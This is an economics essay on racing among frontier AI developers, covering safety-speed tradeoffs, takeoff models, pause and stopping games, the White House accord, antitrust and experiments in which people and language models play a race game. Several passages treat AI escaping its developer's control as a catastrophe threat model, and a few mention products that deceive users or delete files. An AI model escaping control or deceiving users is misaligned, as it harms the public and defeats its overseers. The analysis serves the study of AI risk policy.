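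How fiercely firms compete in the product market also affects these incentives. Gilbert describes work by Jan Boone on firms competing for an invention that lowers costs. When competition is fierce, the most efficient firm would pay the most for the invention and tends to stay ahead. When competition is weak, the least efficient firm would pay the most, so it can catch up. If this carries over to AI, a price war over model access would help today's lowest-cost developer keep its lead.

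### What happened in disk drives

The disk-drive industry is a good test of these predictions because makers repeatedly raced to store more data in the same space. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's model predicts. He controlled for how much room a firm had to improve, whether it was short of money, and whether firms were entering or leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants. This supports the view that rivalry caused the pattern, because firms in those cases have less reason to react to any one rival.

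Mitsuru Igami studied why established disk-drive makers adopted new technology more slowly than new firms did between 1981 and 1998. The established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to move first, but he estimated that fear of taking sales from their own older products explained at least 51 percent of their delay.

These studies weaken the argument that a company that falls behind will normally give up. They are much weaker evidence about a contest for a lasting AI lead, because a disk-drive maker that missed one generation could compete for the next, and customers would buy its drives if they were better. The evidence fits the product market for AI models, where developers have also repeatedly overtaken each other, but it can't show how companies would behave if they thought one generation would give the winner a lasting lead.

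### Does AI investment look like a contest for a prize?

AI developers are spending enormous amounts, but they could be doing so because they expect demand to grow. If Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments were spread evenly over ten years, a period chosen only for illustration, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Its sales were running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to grow by about a third to match that. They grew 47 percent in that quarter alone. The commitments are risky, but an ordinary company growing this fast might make them without expecting a final victory.

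Losses are no better as evidence, because OpenAI's estimated loss of $14 billion in 2026 could come from competing for a lasting lead or from winning customers who will pay more later.

A contest can produce heavy spending without ever producing a single winner. Corchón notes that Tullock's formula can describe each firm's share of the prize instead of its chance of winning all of it. If three developers divided 100 of profit in proportion to their spending, they would spend 67 in total, the same as in a winner-take-all raffle. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a similar formula for AI companies. In its main example, the companies continuously divide profits according to how advanced their technology is.

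Better evidence would come from situations in which the two motives lead developers to do different things.

| Situation | A bet on growing demand | A contest for a lasting lead |
|---|---|---|
| A new model is ready and safe to sell | The developer sells it soon | The developer may keep it for its own research |
| Expected profit from sales falls | The developer cuts research | The developer keeps spending while it thinks it can win |
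| A rival makes a research advance that it can't yet sell | The developer changes little | The developer speeds up if the race is close |

The clearest sign of a contest would be a developer spending on capability it doesn't sell. For example, it might keep a finished model to itself for longer than safety testing requires, or turn away profitable customers to do research with no planned product. Using many chips for research is weaker evidence, because most research is meant to produce the next thing the developer sells. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so it would soon lose customers if it cut research. Records of how much computing power Anthropic kept for research during its shortage in the spring of 2026, and what that research was for, would help show whether it was trying to win a contest or develop products to sell.

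Continued investment despite falling margins is more ambiguous evidence of a contest. Suppose a developer's sales triple from $100 billion to $300 billion while its gross margin halves from 50 to 25 percent. Its gross profit rises from $50 billion to $75 billion, so an ordinary company would have good reason to keep investing. A contest is a more likely explanation if developers keep raising their research budgets after their own forecasts of total profit have fallen. Even then, managers might be slow to admit a mistake, or be tied to contracts they signed when the forecasts were better.

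Sutton's work on sunk costs shows that companies in an ordinary market may have to match each other's spending to keep their customers, so a developer's reaction to a rival does not by itself show that the race is winner-take-all. Speeding up after a rival automated part of its research would be stronger evidence than speeding up after a rival released a popular product. If developers believed that the winner would take everything and that overtaking was impossible, those far behind should quit. Meta was a step behind the frontier in September 2026 but kept developing new models, which suggests that it expected either to catch up or to earn enough from a lower place.

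Companies' stated goals are currently stronger evidence than their spending that they are in a contest for a prize. Anthropic is pursuing such a prize with the plan for self-improving AI that thezvi found at the core of its prospectus, although the same research also produces the models it sells. Most current spending could help developers both win the prize and attract customers, so it is only weak evidence of how much they would spend if they were competing only for customers.

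## Shared risk: speed, safety and the number of developers

In ordinary competition, a company that cuts corners mostly hurts itself. A disk-drive maker that rushed a faulty drive to market would lose customers to its rivals. But if a hurriedly trained advanced AI model escaped its developer's control and caused a catastrophe, careful rivals would lose their businesses too, and the public would suffer most of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on other people an *externality*. Models of price competition, lock-in and patent races leave this one out, so they can't show when stronger competition makes everyone less safe.

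### When safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an influential model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each starts with some capability and chooses a safety level, which is subtracted from that capability. The team with the most capability left wins, and the probability that its AI works safely equals its safety level. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that chooses a safety level of 0.6 competes with 0.9. If it wins, there is a 40 percent chance of disaster.

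Suppose the stronger team's only rival has a capability of 1.1, both teams know this, and neither gains anything from the other's success. The rival can then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2. To prevent this, the stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.4, the size of its lead, which makes the chance of disaster 60 percent. With a lead of 0.1, the chance would be 90 percent. This is Bertrand competition with safety in place of the profit margin. The stronger team's lead limits how much safety it can choose without risking defeat, and equally capable teams choose no safety at all.

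The danger falls if the teams are less hostile. If the weaker team valued a safe win by its rival half as much as its own, the stronger team could choose a safety level of 0.8. The weaker team could still win by cutting its level to just under 0.4, but would gain nothing by doing so.

Armstrong and his coauthors also found that hostile teams can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. A team that learns it has a close rival may cut safety to almost nothing. Learning that the rival is far behind helps less, because a team that is already fully safe can't become any safer.

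### Knowing how close rivals are

That finding depends on the assumption that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) replaces this assumption with a contest success function in which decisiveness can vary. It finds that more decisive races are, in most cases, at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting safety then raises a team's chance of winning by more.

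Decisiveness also determines whether the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's progress. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. In a highly decisive race, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition. As decisiveness falls, the reduced competition comes to matter more, and public knowledge of progress makes the race safer.

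The leading US developers know that they are close, since public benchmarks show Anthropic and OpenAI almost level. Rivals in this model take the most risk in that position, and how much they take depends on how much a small lead is worth. Secrecy wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and shows that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

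The Manhattan Project shows that better information about a rival does not always stop unnecessary risk-taking. Emery and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged more calculations and tests. Uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason to press on, but the project continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

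Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The overall danger generally grows as the losers account for a larger share of it, because weaker teams cut more corners and every team has a reason to rely on the others' safety work. Countries are similarly tempted to leave cuts in carbon emissions to each other.

### Gan's model of an AI takeoff

Gan estimates the harm from racing during the *takeoff*, the period that starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers each divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Their computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up as the AIs improve.

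Safety research makes every later model less dangerous. A developer that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it.

A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three stand to earn. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize. A developer that finishes the takeoff after *T* months wins with probability

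*e*<sup>−κ*T*</sup> / (the sum of every developer's *e*<sup>−κ*T*</sup>)

Here κ (kappa) is decisiveness. Gan sets it at 0.075 per month, so each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year of lead multiplies them by about 2.5. Only the differences between arrival dates matter, so if all three developers arrived a year later, their chances would be unchanged.

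This is why developers acting together would accept delays that each would refuse alone. Gan measures the benefit of a month's delay by how much it lowers the *cumulative hazard*, the total of the monthly risks over the takeoff. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 12 percent, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if the reduction exceeds a hurdle, which depends on who decides and what speed can win:

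- **0.25 percent under a common rule.** All three developers wait together, so none loses ground. The only cost is that they get their money a month later, which Gan values at 0.25 percent.
- **0.75 percent if each decides alone but speed doesn't affect the prize.** A developer that waits delays its whole reward but reduces only its own third of the industry's risk. The month therefore has to be three times as valuable.
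- **8.3 percent if each decides alone and speed helps win the prize.** Waiting now also improves the rivals' odds, which adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle.

The three hurdles are *r*, *Nr* and *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In the baseline, π is one half.

If waiting another month would lower the cumulative hazard by 3 percent, all three developers would still refuse to wait while racing. They would wait under a common rule, and each would wait without one if being faster brought no advantage.

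| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate decisions, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A takeoff of 69 months on 0.06 percent of computing power is possible only because Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling whatever the developers do. By the end of the takeoff, they would have about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start. Investors would be unlikely to pay for this growth if almost none of the computing power went into better models. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months is easier to imagine. Under that rule, developers would put 7.7 percent of their computing power into research and finish in 30 months, with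 a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 percent, which a common rule lowers to about 4 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these aren't for a takeoff at full speed, which would presumably be more dangerous.

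Gan's explanation of the race fails at risks that low. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a month's delay at the assumed racing speed lowers the cumulative hazard by only 0.63 percent. That is below the 0.75 percent hurdle, so developers would race at least that fast even if speed gave them no advantage. When the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed speed.

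Gan also assumed that speed and fitted κ to it. At that speed, discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent hurdle, so the prize must explain the rest. If developers hurry for some other reason, the model wrongly includes their haste in the contest. They might think the danger is small. They might also need new AI models to keep their present customers, as Anthropic does, but Gan's model leaves out revenue during the takeoff. The 8.3 percent hurdle therefore can't show how much of today's haste comes from a race for a lasting lead.

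Even within the model, the share of the reduction in risk that comes from ending the contest depends on the order of the changes. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If each developer first takes full account of the danger its own research creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 percent, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent.

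The order of the calculation matters because the two causes reinforce each other. To justify giving up any advantage, including better odds of winning, a developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates needs three times as large a reduction in hazard as one that counts all of it. Without the prize, the developer has much less advantage to give up. Attributing 91 percent of the added risk to the contest would therefore be misleading without stating the order.

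### Why easy switching can make a race safer

κ is where the product market enters Gan's model, because it is lower when customers can easily move to a later model. Halving or doubling κ changes the race considerably:

| κ per month | Chance of winning with a one-year lead over two rivals | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 44% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| 0.075 | 55% | 18 months | 75% |
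| 0.15 | 75% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Unless self-improving AI makes an early arrival decisive anyway, lower switching costs should therefore make haste less rewarding.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about when developers release their models. It considers two developers who can each launch now or test first and launch later. Whoever launches first keeps more of the market, partly because of switching costs.

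Suppose each of two developers independently has a 20 percent chance of having built an unsafe model, which testing would always reveal. Serving the whole market with a safe model earns $100 million in each of two periods, while launching an unsafe one costs $500 million and forces its withdrawal. Launching alone without a test therefore loses $20 million on average in the first period. But there is a 64 percent chance that both models are safe. If the first to launch would then keep 90 percent of the market instead of 50 percent, its early start is worth an extra $25.6 million on average. Both developers therefore launch untested, and each expects to make $38 million over the two periods instead of the $48 million it would have made if both had waited.

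If the first developer to launch could keep only 70 percent of the market, the early start would be worth $12.8 million and both developers would test. A portability rule that made it easier to leave the first supplier could have this effect, even if it was meant only to help customers.

Competition can also make developers wait too long. If two models are likely to share the same flaws and testing is unreliable, each developer may wait to see whether the other's launch reveals a danger. Choi and colleagues find that this free riding can leave too few developers in the market at first, even if the only goal is to maximize their combined profits.

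### What happens as more developers join

Gan finds that additional developers make the race faster. Going from two developers to four raises the hurdle for a month's delay from 5 to 10.6 percent, shortens the takeoff from 27.7 to 14.6 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 percent. With more developers, each accounts for a smaller part of the total danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

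These figures assume that the industry's danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five developers.

In the four-developer case, 95 percent of computing power goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety, leaving none for customers. A real developer would lose its revenue long before the takeoff ended. The result may reflect how strongly the developers want to hurry, but it can't predict what they would do while they still depended on sales.

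Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, compare industries in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The industries have the same total resources but different numbers of firms, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When the resources are spread over more firms, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

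Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. With two equal firms, one that spends 10 percent more on speed raises its chance from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. With four firms, its chance rises from 25 to 26.8 percent, a relative gain of about 7 percent. The firm gives up the same amount of safety in both cases but gains proportionally more when it has more rivals. If a firm's chance of avoiding disaster equals the share of its resources that it spends on safety, two firms will each put 33 percent of their resources into speed, and four firms will each put in 43 percent.

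With enough firms racing, the chance of disaster can become so high that even the winner expects a net loss. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and a disaster costs every firm 300. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the winner expects to gain 20. At 30 percent, it expects to lose 20. But a firm that lets a rival win expects to lose 90, because it faces the same disaster with no chance at the prize, so it keeps racing. In this example, winning brings an expected loss once the chance of disaster exceeds 25 percent, and the critical number of firms is the number that pushes the chance past that level.

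Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below this critical number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting chips could therefore raise the chance of disaster in an industry with few developers.

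Greater danger might make firms race harder or stop, depending on what they expect to happen if they stay behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region expands as the catastrophe gets worse. Followers in that model can expect to gain almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind still earns a profit, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Frontier AI looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model while followers can still sell good AI systems, but it would move toward the other if developers came to believe that the leader would take everything.

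The number of developers depends partly on the race itself, although the discussion so far has treated it as set by policy or chance. Naudé and Dimitri (2019) point out in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* that only the most competitive teams will enter a winner-takes-all race. Races in which the winner takes more may therefore have fewer but more reckless participants. The number of developers is a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows why there are so few.

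### Open publication, restraint and the White House accord

Gan finds that open publication could slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain from speed. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, so the developer would have to consider all the danger created by that advance.

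This depends on complete and immediate publication. A developer that published after a delay, or kept some of its research private, would regain part of its advantage. Foreign rivals would also learn from the findings. Gan counts only the danger that AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend and escapes their control, so the model leaves out the harm people could do with published methods. It also assumes that a valuable prize remains, though Bertrand competition might eliminate most of that prize if all developers had the same knowledge.

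In Gan's model, restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule for all three. If one developer cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction that would occur if all three followed the limit. With a milder limit of 10 percent, the rivals barely slow, to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent.

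Still, the rivals do slow down, even though developers often justify racing by saying that others would press ahead. But this result depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly the size at which a small act of restraint by one developer has no effect on the others. With a smaller prize, they would respond by speeding up. The Harris School reports that rivals also slow down in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model if one firm can convincingly commit to a safer pace, which may leave all of them better off. A public promise probably isn't convincing, because the firm could gain by breaking it.

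On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its voluntary terms, each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor, and create an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

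Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from hurrying. The accord could make the race less dangerous if its audits led to more safety work. In the model, if every developer raised safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The developers would undo part of the benefit by using all their remaining computing power for capability research. That again leaves none for serving customers, so the model probably exaggerates this response. The model also can't show whether the audits would work, and the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results.

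### The conflict with competition policy

Competition authorities normally want more sellers and distrust agreements between them. In these models, adding developers increases the danger, and an agreement to slow down reduces it. Choi and colleagues cite reports on AI competition from authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan, and say that none has systematically studied how competition affects safety.

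An agreement to slow research could also look a lot like a cartel. If developers all agreed to delay the next generation of models, they could earn money from the current one for longer. Customers would wait longer for better models, but they would get better service from existing ones because developers would have more computing power to spare. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

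US law leaves some room for such an agreement. The Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan suggests separating safety standards and limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring says that even the White House accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns. The risk is real because companies compete by releasing new models, and executives who discuss when the next one should be ready are discussing the timing of that competition.

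The Harris School quotes Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who developed the fixed-pool model, as favoring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. She and her coauthors also see a possible role for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could encourage private developers to be more cautious.

Having fewer developers creates other dangers. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all depend on a few models, a flaw in one could disrupt many of them at once. The remaining companies would also have more power over customers and politics. Critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

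A single developer would not necessarily be safe either. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist launches too early if it pays too little for the harm it causes. Suppose a safe model earns the company $1 billion and gives customers another $1 billion of benefit, while an unsafe one causes $10 billion of harm. The company will launch at the right time if it has to pay for $5 billion of that harm. If it pays less, it will take too much risk. Gan's common rule has the same weakness, because it maximizes the developers' expected earnings and leaves out harm to everybody else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that well-designed liability can discourage unsafe deployment. If developers have to pay for harm, regulators don't need to decide how many developers there should be.

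Defenders of competition can reply that customers will pay for safety. Businesses want AI that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, and a developer whose model is withdrawn as unsafe would leave the market to its rivals. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that how companies make money from AI may raise or lower customers' demand for safety and security.

This reply is strongest for faults that customers can notice and that mainly hurt them. A bank may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts. It has little reason to pay to reduce the risk that the developer's next model, still in training, will escape control, because its competitors would benefit just as much. Some of the most serious risks may also arise inside the developer, before a model is ready to sell. Competition for customers can therefore make products more reliable even as the race for capability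 becomes more dangerous.

### Experiments with people and language models

Two studies from 2026 tested how players behave in a simplified AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online, paired them and told them they ran competing technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

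In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

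In the 90 percent version, two players who always chose safety for nine rounds would make 59 points each, while two who never did would expect about 7 each. But if one player always chose safety, the other could expect 99 points by choosing unsafe development once, winning the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Players therefore have a strong reason to take at least a little risk.

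The researchers' advance predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found in a later search was that people responded to their opponent. When the players were level and a player had just chosen safety, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development as if the opponent had also chosen safety.

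The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's opening move. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their findings are exploratory and don't establish cause and effect.

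Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from people, using the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

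These rates don't show that one company's models are safer than another's. Among the models the researchers tested with different instructions, describing the player as willing to take risks instead of cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this thoroughly with a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. More capable models may do better.

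Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. These races aren't a good test of the prediction that more developers make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

A player's setback in this game hurts only that player, which is the most important difference from frontier AI. The experiments therefore test whether people and models take risks to win, but not whether they would risk ruining everyone else. Companies also have boards, regulators and reputations, and far more time to plan than volunteers playing for small sums online. The finding most likely to carry over is that players respond to their opponent's last move, since executives also watch their rivals. A version in which one player's setback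 wiped out both players' earnings would be closer to the problem developers face, especially if players could make binding agreements to slow down.

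## What a developer loses by slowing down or stopping

Suppose, for illustration, that three equal developers each earn a margin of $1 billion a month from selling access to their models, before training costs. One delays its next model by six months to do more safety work, while the other two release theirs on time. How much the delay costs that developer depends mostly on which model of competition applies.

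### One six-month delay in each model

If customers can switch freely and all want the newest model, they leave when the rivals release theirs and return six months later, so the developer loses $6 billion. It would lose less if its rivals didn't have enough chips to serve everyone, or if some customers were happy with the older model. In strict Bertrand competition, it would have had no margin to lose.

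The loss is larger if departing customers get locked in with a rival. Suppose a quarter of them sign two-year contracts at the start of the delay. They stay away for another 18 months after the developer's new model arrives, which costs the developer a further $4.5 billion.

But contracts can also protect the developer. If all its customers have two-year contracts that end at different times, only a quarter of them can leave during the delay. Those customers each sign with a rival for two years, so the developer again loses $6 billion, spread over 30 months.

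The loss is larger in a growing market. If companies new to AI sign two-year contracts with the rivals during the six months, and together they would have paid the developer $300 million a month, the developer loses another $7.2 billion. With free switching, it would have lost only about $0.9 billion from these companies, because they could have moved to it as soon as its model was ready. These figures overstate the loss if the developer would have needed steep discounts to win those customers.

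Training costs can make even a temporary loss of revenue dangerous. If each developer spends $8 billion a year on training, it normally has $4 billion left. A developer delayed by six months earns only $6 billion that year and has to find $2 billion elsewhere, while each rival has up to $3 billion more to spend on its next model. Without a rich parent company, the delayed developer would have to persuade investors that it could catch up.

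In a contest for a prize, the six-month delay lowers the developer's chance of winning. At Gan's decisiveness of 0.075 a month, it multiplies the developer's odds against each rival by *e*<sup>−0.45</sup>, or 0.64. The developer's chance falls from 33 percent to 0.64/2.64, or about 24 percent, and the chance of each of its two rivals rises to 38 percent. If the prize is worth more than about $65 billion, this drop costs the developer more than six months of sales. The developer's chance would fall to 29 percent if decisiveness were half as large, and to 17 percent if it were twice as large.

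*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that pausing research at the start of a takeoff delays its end by less than the length of the pause, because computing power keeps growing while the developer waits. Under Gan's assumptions, a six-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff would delay its end by only about 2.4 months, and the developer's chance of winning would fall to 30 percent. A pause just before the end would delay it by nearly the full six months. Pausing early therefore causes much less delay, as long as the developer can still afford to add chips.

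The developer may also return with a weaker model than its rivals have by then. Suppose this costs it $3 billion in the first year after its release. If the developer catches up quickly enough to halve the loss every year, its losses from the weaker model will never total more than $6 billion. If the rivals' lead helps them pull further ahead and the loss grows by half every year, the developer loses about $24 billion over four years and its whole margin from the fifth year on. Whether the loss shrinks or grows depends on whether this feedback adds more to the lead than catch-up removes.

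| Model | Cost of a six-month delay | When the loss ends |
|---|---|---|
| Free switching | $6 billion | When the new model arrives |
| A quarter of customers sign elsewhere for two years | $10.5 billion | 18 months after the new model arrives |
| Contest for a prize | 9 percentage points off the chance of winning | Never, if a rival wins |
| Rivals' lead fades | $6 billion, then up to $6 billion more | Gradually |
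| Rivals' lead feeds itself | $6 billion, then $24 billion over four years | Never |

### Why both firms may stop

The rivals in this example continue regardless of what the delayed developer does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when a rival would stop as well. Two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and neither can restart. After stopping, a firm still sells what it has built, but it earns less as its rival pulls ahead. A disaster would leave both firms with nothing. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it ends only when both firms have stopped.

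Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 5 percent if its rival stood still. The firm would continue at a monthly risk of 3 percent, but would want to stop once the risk passed 5 percent. The 5 percent gain is the most optimistic estimate the firm could make, because it would gain less if its rival were advancing too.

If both firms are still racing when the risk reaches 5 percent and A stops, B sees this immediately. B then stops too, because another month of racing isn't worth the risk even when its rival has stopped. A can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger without giving B the market. Neither firm therefore goes past this point. The same reasoning works with more than two firms.

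The firms also won't stop before the point where a monopolist would, because the last one still racing has at least as much to gain from going further as a monopolist has.

How far the firms go between these limits depends partly on the leader's share of the profits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the firms always split the profits evenly, both stop at a technology level of 1.0. If a lead of one unit brings a firm 73 percent of the profits, the limits rise to about 1.9 and 3.5. If it brings 88 percent, the upper limit is about 4.7. A larger advantage for the leader makes both firms accept more danger before they stop, even though they can observe each other perfectly.

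### Slow detection and doubts about a rival

Stopping first is riskier if the rival takes time to notice. In the meantime, the rival keeps advancing, the firm that stopped loses sales, and the danger continues. If the rival is slow enough to notice, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster strikes. They could still stop together if each expected the other to stop.

Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows what is at stake. If its unit of time is a year, disaster comes after one year of racing on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 25 percent. A firm's business is then worth:

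- 1.2 times its current annual profit if both race until disaster
- 0.7 times if it stops and its rival never does
- 10 times if both stop immediately

A firm that stops alone gives up 37 percent of the value of its business, but the value rises more than eightfold if its rival stops at once. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile unless the rival would take more than 15 years on average to notice. Detection faster than that rules out endless racing in this example. The firms may still go somewhat past the point where both want to stop, because each would prefer the other to stop first, but this overshoot becomes small as detection gets faster.

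Customers would notice within months if an AI developer stopped releasing better models, so slow detection is unlikely to make developers race forever. Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop is a more serious problem. In the same example, if detection takes two years on average, neither firm will ever stop when each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival is otherwise likely to keep going. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms will race forever is at most 4 percent.

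These thresholds are low because the danger is so extreme. If disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, the same formulas imply that both firms would race forever unless each saw at least about a 38 percent chance that its rival was willing to stop. Firms need much more trust to stop when the danger is more moderate but still great enough that both want to stop together.

Faster detection can make an agreement to stop harder to keep, because a firm can wait and check whether its rival has stopped. Suppose each firm in the original example thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes three years, they can stop together, because waiting that long to check is too dangerous. If detection takes one year, each prefers to wait for the other, so neither stops. If detection takes six months, a firm can stop first, because a willing rival will follow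 soon enough.

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements may make rivals somewhat more willing to trust each other, but they involve no sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm must also give up development for good, which neither man offered to do.

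### Letting a rival go first

A developer can profit more by waiting when a rival's release reveals whether its own model is safe, which can happen when the two developers' models are likely to share the same flaws.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that two developers' models are both unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Serving the whole market with a safe model earns $100 million in each of two periods. An unsafe release costs $500 million and forces the developer to withdraw the model. If both developers release now, they share the market and the losses, and each expects to make $30 million.

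If one developer waits while the other releases, it enters the market only if the rival's model proves safe. In the model of Choi and colleagues, whether it should wait depends on how many customers the early developer keeps:

| Share the early developer keeps | Expected profit from waiting | Expected profit from releasing now | Better choice when the rival releases now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $32 million | $30 million | Wait |
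| 70% | $24 million | $30 million | Release now |

With a 60 percent share and internal tests that catch 80 percent of unsafe models, one developer releases now and makes $28 million on average, while the other waits and makes $32 million. The developer that waits makes more because its rival pays to find out whether the models are safe. If the tests were perfect, neither would gain by releasing alone and both could wait.

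Choi and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model before it does more damage. This assumption fits a product that deceives its users or deletes their files, but not a model that escapes control during training. In that case, a developer that waits may suffer the same disaster as its rival. A developer may therefore lose little by holding back a finished product but still fear losing a great deal if it stops training its next model.

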